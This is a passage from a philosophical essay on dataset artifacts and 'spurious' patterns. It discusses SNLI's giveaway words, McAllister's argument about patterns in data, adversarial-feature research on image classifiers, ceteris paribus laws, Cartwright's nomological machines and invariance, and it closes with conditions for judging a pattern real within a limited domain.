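The table applies the five senses to the cues discussed so far. No sense consistently picks out the cues that fail outside the dataset. Under the non-causal sense, the tide is spurious, although it is a real regularity, and SNLI's giveaway words are not. Instability comes closest, but someone who compared only MultiNLI's genres would not have counted those words as spurious either. "If used alone" marks a cue that a competent person would combine with others.

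| Cue and what it predicts | Non-causal? | Unstable? | Irrelevant to the task? | Unlike human reasoning? | Harmful? | Holds outside the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleeping" in a hypothesis: contradiction | No, the label led to the word | Only if the writing task changes | If used alone | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Copyright tag: horse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrinkled grey skin: elephant | No | Not in photographs, but in drawings | No | If used alone | No | Yes |
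| "Amazing": favourable review | No | Hardly | If used alone | If used alone | No | Yes |
| Bright night: large tide | Yes | Only near artificial light | No | No | No | Yes |
| Name of a minority group: online abuse | No, hostility leads abusers to use it | No | If used alone | If used alone | Yes | Yes |

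## Whether every pattern in the data reflects something in the world

Whichever sense of "spurious" people use, they assume that some patterns in a dataset reflect the world and others don't. The philosopher James McAllister thinks nobody can tell the two apart. In his view, if any pattern in a dataset is evidence of something in the world, they all are. So if the outline of a horse is such evidence, the copyright tag and SNLI's giveaway words are too.

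### Data and phenomena

McAllister was responding to James Bogen and James Woodward, who distinguished data from *phenomena* in 1988. Suppose somebody measures the melting temperature of many samples of lead. The readings are data, and they vary with the thermometer and the sample's purity. The phenomenon is that lead melts at a fixed temperature. Bogen and Woodward held that theories explain phenomena rather than individual readings. The evidence for a phenomenon is a pattern in the data, in this case a flat line through scattered points.

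They thought the world contained fairly few phenomena, but a set of readings contains many patterns. McAllister objects that they had no coherent way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Woodward later suggested that a pattern isn't evidence of a phenomenon if what remains after removing it isn't random. McAllister (2009), in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, answers with measurements of microwave radiation from the sky. These contain a constant background of about 2.7 K, which cosmologists trace to the early universe. They also contain a warm pole and a cool pole on opposite sides of the sky, with an amplitude of about 0.0034 K, which cosmologists trace to the Earth's motion. Removing either pattern leaves the other, so neither remainder is random, yet cosmologists accept both patterns.

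Woodward's test doesn't help with SNLI either. The premise accounts for many of the labels that a hypothesis-only rule gets wrong, so those errors aren't random, but the workers' writing habits are still real.

### McAllister's argument

McAllister starts from the claim that people know about structures in the world only through patterns in data. There is therefore no point in distinguishing two structures unless the data differ in some way. Nineteenth-century physicists thought a current had one cause when a magnet moved past a wire and another when the wire moved past the magnet. The galvanometer readings were the same in both cases, and Einstein concluded in 1905 that there was only one phenomenon. By the same standard, anyone who says that only some patterns reflect the world has to point to a difference between those patterns and the rest.

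He then points out that any dataset is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder:

E(x) = A(x) + R(x)

Here E is the dataset, A is the pattern and R is the remainder, which McAllister calls noise without implying that anyone made an error. For example, the readings 3, 5, 4, 6 equal 4, 4, 4, 4 plus −1, 1, 0, 2, and they also equal 100, 0, 100, 0 plus −97, 5, −96, 6. The second pattern fits much worse, but the sum is just as exact. In this sense every dataset contains every pattern, each with its own level of noise.

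McAllister sets two conditions for a test that picks out the real patterns. The test can't assume that the world has a particular structure, since the patterns are supposed to reveal that structure. It also can't depend on a human choice, such as counting only patterns with less than 10% noise, because that can't determine which structures exist. He argues that both of Dennett's criteria, prediction and compression, fail as tests.

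McAllister says that projectibility only compares noise levels. In the earlier example, the rule that "not" marks a false sentence was wrong for 10% of the paid writers' sentences and half of what people ordinarily say. Most people would say the pattern failed to carry over. McAllister would say that both sets contain it, with 10% noise in one and 50% in the other, and that the difference doesn't show whether the pattern corresponds to something in the world.

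He argues against compression because the pattern that compresses the data best can change while the structure behind a real pattern stays the same. Suppose some structure sets 1,000 dots to black or white in a pattern P. Let Q be another arrangement that differs from P at 500 dots and that nothing in the world produced. The table leaves out the bits needed to state each pattern.

| What the other causes do | Dots matching P | Dots matching Q | Bits using P | Bits using Q |
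|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a random 10% of the dots | 900 | 500 | 469 | 1,000 |
| Flip 400 of the 500 dots where P and Q differ | 600 | 900 | 971 | 469 |

The structure behind P is the same in both rows, but Q gives the shorter description in the second row. McAllister concludes that how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else affected the data, and that it can't show whether the pattern itself has a cause.

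Finally, he argues that because the world causes the whole of a dataset, some part of the world must cause each component of it, so every pattern is a trace of something. The 2009 paper also claims that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures, and that the world contains all possible structures. The 2026 chapter leaves the number of structures open, though he still favours the stronger view.

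### What SNLI's pattern is evidence of

The conclusion that every pattern has a cause is quite plausible for dataset artifacts. The hypothesis-only pattern in SNLI is evidence of how people write when they have to make up a sentence about a caption that is true, one that is false and one that could be either. Somebody studying how people do this could use SNLI as data and treat the content of the captions as noise. McAllister gives a similar case from astronomy. Astrophysicists who photographed the spectra of stars from the ground disregarded the lines added by atmospheric ozone, but Elizabeth Griffin later used those photographs to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

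If a pattern can be noise for one study and evidence for another, it helps to ask what it is a real pattern of. The giveaway words are a real pattern in the workers' writing, but people wrongly treated models' success with them as evidence of skill at inference. Von Osten similarly mistook his horse's responses to the questioners' head movements for arithmetic. McAllister allows scientists to choose which patterns to study for any reason, so he can accept that someone building an inference system should avoid the giveaway words. He denies only that this choice shows which patterns are real.

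### Does every component have a cause?

McAllister claims that every component of a dataset must have a cause. One objection is that a total can have a cause even if some of the numbers that add up to it don't. For example, a bag weighs 7 kg because it holds 3 kg of apples and 4 kg of potatoes. Its weight also equals 1,000 kg minus 993 kg, but nothing in the bag corresponds to either of those numbers.

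McAllister considers the complaint that nobody has found a cause for most such patterns. He replies that science is incomplete and that the pattern itself is the evidence. But if every dataset contains every pattern, any readings would have contained this one, so finding it can't favour one account of the world over another. Only the pattern's noise level can, because it depends on the readings.

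McAllister rejects noise thresholds because people choose them, but chance is one threshold that isn't arbitrary. When two labels are equally common, a rule that is wrong half the time saves no bits, while a rule that is wrong 49% of the time saves a few if the dataset is large enough. Dennett's requirement that a pattern predict better than chance therefore seems to meet McAllister's second condition.

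McAllister's rearrangement of causes also works differently from how he describes it. To make Q the better code, the other causes must flip dots mainly where P and Q differ. They then produce Q, so Q now has a cause. The change resembles a distribution shift, like the one Zech and colleagues created when they varied how many pneumonia cases came from each hospital. There too, the link between the hospital's marks and the diagnosis had an ordinary cause. McAllister's example shows that the pattern that compresses best may not be the one a researcher cares about, but it doesn't show that compression can favour a pattern with no cause.

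### Using knowledge of how people collected the data

McAllister's first condition seems to rule out the obvious way to separate the writers' habits from the logic of inference, which is to find out how the researchers made the dataset. Woodward had argued that scientists approach their data with well-supported assumptions, such as that an element's melting point depends only on its atomic number. McAllister answers that the support for such an assumption is itself a pattern in earlier data, so relying on it only moves the problem to that data.

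That answer has some merit as an objection to a complete theory of what exists, but little as an objection to a claim about SNLI. Bowman's team knew the instructions because they had written them. Poliak and colleagues then looked at MPE, whose sentences nobody had written to fit a label, and could not detect the hypothesis-only pattern there. If we can't use knowledge of how a dataset was made as evidence until someone has proved from scratch which patterns are real, then we can't use experiments as evidence either, since every experimenter relies on knowing what she changed.

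The philosopher Katherine Brading makes a related reply in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*. She asks whether McAllister's challenge is anything more than general scepticism. She accepts that all patterns are compatible with the data, but thinks this is trivial and that only some patterns are *robust*. A robust pattern appears repeatedly under the same procedure with a stated limit on noise, and can also be found in different ways.

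Brading thinks that using background knowledge to find robust patterns is somewhat circular but not empty, and she compares it to Newton's first law, which says that a body moves uniformly unless a force acts on it. The law involves some circularity, because people use the laws to pick a standard of uniform motion and use that standard to state the laws. But it still has content, because people can choose the standard so that all the remaining forces follow a few simple laws of interaction between bodies, and the world might not have allowed that. Without that requirement, anyone could declare a chosen body to be moving uniformly and invent forces to explain how everything else moves.

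SNLI's giveaway words are fairly robust in Brading's sense. Two quite different classifiers found them, similar patterns turned up in MultiNLI's fiction and telephone calls, and GPT-4 produced them when given the same instructions. Robustness is a good reason to think that the workers' habits are real, but it doesn't show that they have anything to do with inference. Brading accepts something close to this. She thinks McAllister's argument does establish that robustness can't justify the claim that the world has one unique structure, because different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests.

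### Patterns that an instrument adds

A systematic pattern in a set of measurements can also come from the instrument, and philosophers and engineers call such a pattern a *processing artifact*. It arises from the interaction between the instrument and the world, so it is neither random noise nor simply a feature of the thing measured.

The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes a listener, although the horn itself doesn't change. This is the Doppler effect, and a listener who doesn't know about it will wrongly conclude that the horn changed. Listeners can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed if they understand this. Weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate the speed of rain.

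Another example is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often approximate a repeating signal by adding up sine waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is a good indicator of where the jump is, so it could help someone time heartbeats, but someone reading voltages to set a pacemaker would get a value that is too high.

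Both artifacts carry real information, and both mislead people who misunderstand where they come from. Unlike SNLI's giveaway words, which stay in the data whichever program analyses it, processing artifacts like these may disappear when somebody examines the same thing with a different instrument. For a trained network, the equivalent of the instrument is its design and training.

### Features that people can't see

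*Adversarial examples* are the best-known case in which it is unclear whether a pattern belongs to the data or to the network. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. For example, after researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, a network labelled it a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were often using patterns that really do predict the labels, whereas many researchers had taken such errors for flaws in the networks.

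They define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robust* if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

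Suppose the average of y × f(x) is 0.6 for one feature and 0.2 for another. If an adversary can lower the first average by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the first feature is robust because its average stays positive, at 0.5. The second average falls to −0.3, so that feature now points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards both features because its objective doesn't include an adversary.

To test whether non-robust features are useful on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They chose a wrong class for each training picture and changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary trained network would classify it as that class. They then labeled it with that class. To a person, every label would look wrong. In one version, the wrong class depended on the right one, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "horse".

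They trained a new network on these pictures only and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. A network that had learned what the pictures look like to people would call every dog a horse. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, quotes the original results as showing that a network trained this way was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

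A label takes 3.32 bits to encode if the ten classes are equally common. A code that gives the network's answer a probability of 0.437 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes takes about 2.77 bits, which saves 0.55 bits per label. By Dennett's criterion, the unaltered test photographs therefore contain a real pattern that people can't see, a possibility he allowed for. But the test photographs came from the same collection process as the training ones, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for photographs someone else collected.

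Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly robust features. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until its internal response in a network trained to resist adversarial changes matched that of the original. Networks trained on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way were accurate and much harder to fool. When the researchers made the pictures using an ordinary network instead of the resistant one, the networks trained on them were accurate but had almost no resistance to adversarial changes. So the dataset affects how easy it is to fool a network.

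### The objections in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several responses. Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are just flaws in one network. At each step, he changed the picture to push the network under attack towards the wrong class and ten other networks towards the right one. He then repeated the experiment with wrong labels, always using the next class in the list as the wrong one.

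In the table, a "per pixel" limit caps the change to each pixel, while a "total" limit caps the size of the change to the whole picture. The last two columns give the new network's answers to unaltered photographs.

| Limit and method | Altered pictures fool the original network | They also fool a new one | New network gives the right class | New network gives the next class in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
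| Per pixel, standard method | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Per pixel, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total, standard method | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's changes, the new network learned from what the pictures looked like, as a person would, and so gave the wrong class. With the standard changes, it learned partly from the visible content and partly from the invisible pattern. The invisible pattern had more influence than the visible content in only one of the two standard runs, so these results are weaker support for Ilyas and colleagues than the 43.7% result. Nakkiran's limit on the total change was five times the limit used for the 43.7% result.

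He also made a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can classify such pictures even after large changes. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels was easy to fool with a tiny change, but one trained for a single pass through the data was not. The weakness came from memorising errors rather than from a fragile pattern in the classes.

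Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks or teach a new network anything useful, which is what they would expect if useful features are why adversarial examples carry over between networks.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace (2019) found that the tiny changes aren't necessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it got 63.1% of the test set right, then used it to label the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on those unaltered pictures scored 49.7% on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothes as digits, for example calling a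 dress an 8. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and that Ilyas and colleagues had found a special case of this.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the leaked information is useful features, which is their own hypothesis. For example, the first network may have linked green backgrounds to frogs and therefore labelled a horse on grass as a frog. A new network can learn the same link from the mislabelled horse, and it will often be right about real frogs. This is a good answer to Wallace, and Nakkiran's examples support it, because their labels also match the first network's answers but teach a new network nothing about the right classes. However, relying on a green background can make a classifier fail on a frog sitting on a road, so a feature can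 be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense and still be a shortcut.

Their definition of non-robust features also includes some that nobody would want to call patterns in their own right. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one would qualify. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but say such a mixture couldn't have produced their results. The adversary would have flipped only the useless part, so a new network would have learned to link the useful part to the wrong class.

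### Changing the way the network learns

If non-robust features come partly from the network, changing how it learns should weaken them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, they made one set of pictures containing only robust features, taken from a network trained to resist adversarial changes, and another containing only non-robust features, taken from an ordinary network. Both networks had learned from labels. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which don't use labels. *Contrastive learning* teaches a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same picture, *diffusion* teaches it to restore a picture from noise, and *masked image modelling* teaches it to fill in missing patches.

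They measured what each network had learned by fitting a simple classifier to its internal responses and dividing the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained from a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures. The table shows results for three of the methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

| How the network learned | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
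|---|---|---|
| From labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features were somewhat useful to networks that learned from labels and almost useless to those that didn't. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where contrastive learning reached 0.433 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

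This fits the idea of a processing artifact, since the pattern weakens when the instrument changes. But the pattern could still be in the photographs. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it helps with every way of learning, and a feature could fail this test just because it helps predict the label but does little to help fill in a missing patch. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with networks of a different design from the one they used to build the data, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one network. The evidence suggests that it depends on both the photographs and the task of predicting labels. Like the Gibbs overshoot, it can support correct predictions without being a recognisable feature of the object.

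Li and colleagues also question whether anyone has extracted robust features from real photographs. Networks that learned from the robust training set without labels were easy to fool, and the one that learned from it with labels did worse against a stronger attack.

### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Hans seemed to understand arithmetic but was using a cue that had nothing to do with it. Boge (2023), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite case, the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network might succeed on a large, poorly understood dataset by using features that hold well beyond it but that no person has a concept for, so scientists couldn't explain its predictions. One of Boge's examples is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in two thirds of cases in a 2020 competition.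 A staff member at Foldit, a protein-folding project, said that an earlier version of AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

Scientists can sometimes identify what information a network is using. In one study that Boge discusses, researchers trained a network to recognise a new particle in simulated collisions. They suspected that it was inferring the particle's mass, which they had not given it. When they reweighted the events so that every mass was equally common, mass was no longer a useful cue, and the network did no better than chance. In a second simulation, it still did somewhat better than chance until they also reweighted the events to even out a quantity describing the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off.

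In another study, a network with three units in its narrowest layer learned to predict how a pendulum would swing. Two of the units tracked the two constants in the physicists' equation for the pendulum, and the third did almost nothing. In both studies, the researchers could interpret the network because they already had the right concept and could check for it.

Boge also warns that a network can learn artifacts of how its data was produced. Physicists often train networks on simulated collisions, and a simulation can contain regularities that real collisions lack. A network that relied on such a regularity would do well on new simulated events. If the physicists removed every quantity they could think of and the network still did better than chance, they would know it was using something else, but they would need data from a real detector to find out whether that was a property of the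 particles or of the simulation.

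## Patterns that hold only in a limited domain

On this proposal, a dataset artifact is a real pattern that holds only in a narrow domain. A network that relied on a quirk of the physicists' simulation would still classify new simulated collisions correctly, but the quirk would be missing from real collisions. SNLI's giveaway words can likewise be described as a real pattern in sentences that people write to fit a label, and the error is to assume that the pattern holds in sentences generally.

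The proposal makes artifacts look less peculiar, because most accepted regularities outside basic physics are limited too. Birds can fly, a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and larger islands have more species, but each has exceptions. If these count as knowledge, a limited range can't by itself disqualify the giveaway words. But then it is unclear what would disqualify any pattern, since every pattern holds somewhere. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem for decades.

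### Laws with exceptions

Economists hold that the price of a good rises when demand for it rises and supply stays the same. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, list exceptions such as mass irrational behaviour, sellers who don't know that demand has risen, and natural disasters. People often qualify such a claim with *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". A *ceteris paribus regularity* holds only under certain background conditions.

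The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out a dilemma in such claims. The claim about prices is false without the phrase "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), but with it the claim seems to be that the price will rise unless it doesn't, because nobody can list everything that might interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives Lange's example of a woman who claims she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", until it is clear that she has claimed nothing.

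The encyclopedia describes two well-known attempts to rescue these laws. Jerry Fodor argued that the missing conditions exist even if a science has no words for them. He called such a condition a *completer*. The completer and the cause together guarantee the effect, but neither does so alone. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared the phrase to a cheque, because anyone who asserts the law promises that some independent factor will explain each exception.

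Both accounts count far too many statements as ceteris paribus laws. According to the encyclopedia, Gerhard Schurz objects that they make "a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo" a true ceteris paribus law, because the completer could be a kangaroo standing there.

The same thing happens with SNLI. Suppose we claim that, ceteris paribus, a hypothesis containing "sleeping" contradicts its premise. A premise about the same people dancing would supply the condition needed to complete the claim. But a premise about a man taking a nap would do the same for the opposite claim, that such a hypothesis follows from its premise. The premises would also explain the exceptions to each claim. Both claims would then be true, but neither would help predict a label.

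Lange thinks scientists can avoid the dilemma because people trained in a field share an understanding of which disturbances matter. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws* (2002), he gives the example that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, except for men who were aristocrats' protégés, had committed fraud, had shown unusual gallantry, "or something like that". Most readers can tell roughly what else would count as an exception.

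This helps less with a new dataset. Researchers used SNLI for about three years before two groups tested whether the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label, so until then they had no shared understanding of where that pattern would stop holding.

Earman and Roberts looked for a version of the idea that makes a definite claim. They arrived at three requirements:

1. Nobody can systematically produce violations of the regularity using the methods of the science in question.
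2. There are conditions under which the regularity is at least approximately true.
3. Those conditions hold in most of the regularity's intended applications.

The laws of thermodynamics meet all three. Small violations are visible under a microscope, but a long history of failed attempts suggests that nobody can build a machine to exploit them. Earman and Roberts think nobody can say precisely what "most of the intended applications" covers in economics and psychology. They regard ceteris paribus laws in those fields as unfinished steps toward something more exact.

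By these requirements, the overlap rule in MultiNLI fails even as a ceteris paribus law. The rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues could generate as many violations as they liked from templates. MultiNLI was also meant to represent inference in general, so its own pairs are only a small part of the intended applications.

Earman and Roberts suggest that such a claim is better stated as a precise correlation in a named population. They cite Jeffery Paige, who studied people in farming societies between 1948 and 1970. Paige found that the political activity of those who worked the land was related to their economic relations with those who did not, after allowing for factors such as nearby urban political parties. This claim is not a law, but it can be tested and may help explain events. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest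 that scientists use "ceteris paribus" to point towards more respectable claims of this kind.

A claim about an artifact can also be restricted to a stated population. For example, among hypotheses that online workers wrote for Flickr captions under SNLI's instructions, about 84% of those containing "sleeping" are contradictions. This claim needs no escape clause for exceptions, because it specifies the population it covers. That population also sets the claim's limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a randomised experiment strongly confirms a regularity only for the population sampled.

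### Arrangements that produce regularities

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argues that many regularities are limited because regular behaviour usually needs what she calls a *nomological machine*. This is a fairly fixed arrangement of parts with fairly stable capacities, which produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment.

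Cartwright's main example is a planet moving round the sun in an ellipse. The parts are two masses, each with the capacity to attract the other. The arrangement also needs *shielding*, meaning that nothing else interferes. Uranus, for example, strayed from its predicted orbit because Neptune was pulling on it. The arrangement matters as much as the parts, since resistors and capacitors thrown together in a paper bag won't conduct a current. Most of these machines are artificial, like her example of an ordinary battery.

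A benchmark is much like a nomological machine, a stable arrangement of parts that produces a regular pattern. SNLI's parts were the captions, the workers and the three labels. Workers could fairly reliably think up a sentence to fit a label. The instructions kept the task the same over hundreds of thousands of repetitions, and "sleeping" came to signal a contradiction. An i.i.d. test set comes from the same arrangement, so it can't show what would happen if the parts were rearranged. Pfungst made this kind of change with the horse Clever Hans, using blinders to block his view of the questioner.

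The researchers who built SNLI designed this machine to produce correctly labelled sentence pairs. It did, but it also produced the giveaway words, which nobody had intended. Cartwright's examples are mostly regularities that people already understand, whereas the regularities that cause trouble in a benchmark are usually ones its builders haven't noticed.

Cartwright also separates a capacity from the behaviour it produces, because the same capacity can produce different outcomes in different arrangements. Two electrons repel each other, but a magnetic field can bend the path of one so that they end up closer together than they started. Taxes tend to raise prices, but in Harold Hotelling's model of a two-good economy, a tax on one good can lower prices.

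The workers' capacity to produce such patterns is therefore more likely to carry over from SNLI than a list of words. This would explain why Poliak and colleagues could not detect the pattern in MPE, where nobody wrote the hypotheses to fit a label. For predicting the artifacts in another dataset, knowing who wrote the sentences and whether they knew the labels would be more useful than searching for words such as "sleeping".

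Cartwright goes much further. She predicts that wherever people find a reliable regularity they understand, they will also find a nomological machine. She also doubts that any theory could cover every factor in a real situation. Earman and Roberts object that, if none could, an unknown factor could always explain a surprise, so any course of events would be compatible with any set of capacities. It would then be hard to see how evidence could support a claim about capacities.

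The objection is strong against her general view of science but weaker against the claim about SNLI, which is based on what happened when other researchers changed a known part of the procedure.

### Interventions

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask what changes a regularity withstands, rather than whether it has exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a generalisation Y = f(X) *invariant* if, for at least two values of X, Y takes the value f(X) when an *intervention* sets X to that value. An intervention changes X directly, and changes other things only through X. This definition therefore requires something to alter X, whereas invariant risk minimisation compares correlations across existing environments.

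Invariance comes in degrees. An equation for plant growth may hold only within a certain range of water and fertiliser. The statement that all golden spheres are less than a mile across may be true, but Woodward and Hitchcock class it as an accident because it is not invariant under any intervention.

SNLI's procedure already included an intervention, since each worker wrote about the same caption for different requested labels. The wording changed with the label, so the generalisation that asking for a contradiction makes "sleeping" more likely is invariant, at least while the rest of the writing task stays the same.

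The link between the copyright tag and horses fails Woodward's invariance test, because pasting the tag onto a picture of a car doesn't turn the car into a horse. The pattern about golden spheres fails it too. But the tag could still predict the content of the next picture, just as a bright night predicts a large tide even though light doesn't move the sea. Invariance is a good way to find out what causes what, but it is too strict as a test of which patterns are real, because it groups correlations that come from a common cause with those that come from luck.

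### Scale

Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists depends on the scale at which we describe the world. Ladyman gives the example that light behaves approximately like straight rays when its wavelength is small compared with the things it meets. The law of the lever applies to a bar only if the bar is effectively rigid under the forces on it. He argues that even the most successful physical theories so far are not true in every domain at every scale. This is compatible with Earman and Roberts's view that the laws of fundamental physics have no exceptions, because Earman and Roberts claim only that the laws would have no exceptions if the theories were true.

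Wallace points out that almost all of physics is about limited subjects such as stars, metals and lasers. A small box of water contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and describing each one takes six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. At a larger scale, physicists describe the same water as a continuous fluid with a density, a pressure and a temperature at each point. Both descriptions are correct, and physicists can derive much of the second from the first.

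An artifact in a dataset exists only across many examples, just as pressure is a property of a gas and not of a single molecule. Each SNLI contradiction about sleeping people can be correctly labelled, as Gururangan and colleagues stressed. Checking a benchmark's items one at a time for mistakes will therefore not find the artifact.

Ladyman adds that the limits of a theory are seldom arbitrary. Wave optics explains why the ray description fails when light spreads out after passing through a narrow gap. Lange gives a case in which the limits follow the purposes of a science. Ecologists describe the number of species S on an island of area A by

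S = c × Aᶻ

where c and z depend on the kind of animal and the group of islands. If z is 0.25, an island ten times as large has about 1.8 times as many species. Crowded chicken farms would break the rule, but Lange says that ecologists leave them out because they are not part of what the rule is for. He also argues that the rule would still hold if birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity, although the law of gravitation would not. So a limited regularity can hold in some circumstances where a more general one fails.

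### Drawing a border around a pattern

All these accounts allow patterns with limits, so they all face the objection that anyone can save a failed pattern by shrinking its domain. In the earlier example, the rule that "not" marks a false sentence was right for half of ordinary remarks. Given 1,000 such remarks, someone could define the domain as the 500 for which the rule is right, and the rule would then be perfect.

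Counting bits shows part of the problem with limiting a rule to the remarks it labels correctly. The rule gives the receiver 500 labels that would otherwise take 500 bits to send. But the sender also has to specify which 500 of the 1,000 remarks belong to the domain, which takes about 995 bits. A short verbal definition, such as "the remarks for which the rule is right", doesn't help, because nobody can apply it without already knowing the labels.

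Someone who claims that a pattern is real in a limited domain can reply to the objection by accepting three conditions:

- People can specify the domain without mentioning the pattern.
- People can obtain new members of the domain.
- Something explains why the pattern stops at the border.

Requiring that a domain be specified independently of the pattern excludes the 500 hand-picked remarks, but not a fixed list. Someone can specify "the pictures in this file" without mentioning any pattern, and some patterns in the file may be pure luck. Requiring that the domain also have new members excludes the list, which has none. This second condition is projectibility again, now with a named domain in which to make the predictions. Both conditions are necessary, because "remarks for which the rule is right" has an endless supply of new members and is excluded only by the first.

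The border of a domain needs an explanation because of cases like "grue". Every emerald that people examine before 2050 is grue. The definition of this domain doesn't mention colour, and people can keep digging up new members until 2050. But nothing will happen to emeralds in 2050, so the border comes from the definition of "grue" and not from the stones.

This requirement is too strong if it means that somebody must already know the explanation. Kepler described the orbit of Mars as an ellipse before Newton's theory could explain why planets depart from perfect ellipses. The pattern was real before then, but nobody could predict which bodies would depart from it, or by how much. It is more reasonable to require that an explanation exists, and to be cautious about applying the pattern to new cases while the explanation is unknown.

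The conditions also don't identify a single domain. For example, "sentences written by SNLI's workers" and "sentences that people write to fit a label" may both satisfy them. People have to test how wide the domain is, and they still have to decide which one they care about.

### Four cues

The table applies the conditions to three cues from earlier sections and to a lucky match in a file of 20 pictures.

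| Cue | Domain | Definable without the pattern? | New members? | Why does it stop at the border? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleeping": contradiction | Hypotheses that people write to fit a label, for captions | Yes | Yes | Elsewhere, writers have no label to fit | Real |
| Wrinkled grey skin: elephant | Photographs of animals | Yes | Yes | Drawings and silhouettes can leave out skin | Real, in a much wider domain |
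| Copyright tag: horse | Pictures pooled from one set of suppliers | Yes | Only if the same pooling continues | Other suppliers don't use the tag | Real but fragile |
| Lucky match: horse | The 20 pictures in one file | Yes, by listing them | No | Nothing explains it | Accident |

The giveaway words meet all three conditions well. Anyone could collect new examples by hiring more workers and giving them SNLI's instructions, and the need to write sentences that fit a given label explains why the pattern is limited to data collected this way. The evidence for that limit is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself because it comes from small datasets.

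Schurz argues that regularities like the one about elephants' skin hold in most cases because living things are usually in their normal states, and their kind would not have survived otherwise. But identifying an elephant by skin also depends on what else is in the pictures, and would be less reliable in a collection with many close-ups of rhinoceroses.

To see how the accidental pattern could arise, suppose somebody checks 1,000 irrelevant properties of the 20 pictures, such as whether the file size is an even number. If each property matches the labels no better than coin tosses, it has about a 0.13% chance of matching at least 17 of the 20, so about one of the 1,000 will do so by luck. Using a property that matches 17 labels to encode all 20 saves about 8 bits, but specifying which of the 1,000 properties was used takes about 10. This pattern therefore fails Dennett's criterion even in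 the file.

About once in a thousand such searches, some property will match all 20 labels. It will use 10 bits to save 20, and so meet the criterion for that file. But the file has no more pictures to test it on. If the searcher applies the rule to later pictures from the same camera, she should expect it to be right half the time.

The copyright tag is the hardest case because its domain is the pooled collection rather than the pictures from one supplier. If the supplier puts the tag on everything, the tag can't separate that supplier's horses from its dogs. It helps only when somebody mixes these pictures with other people's, and when horses are more common among them than among the rest. The pattern would weaken if the supplier began to photograph cars or if the next collector used different sources.

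The marks that identify a hospital on a chest X-ray work the same way, because they can help a network predict pneumonia only when the dataset combines X-rays from several hospitals.

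## Whether web-scale training data removes dataset artifacts

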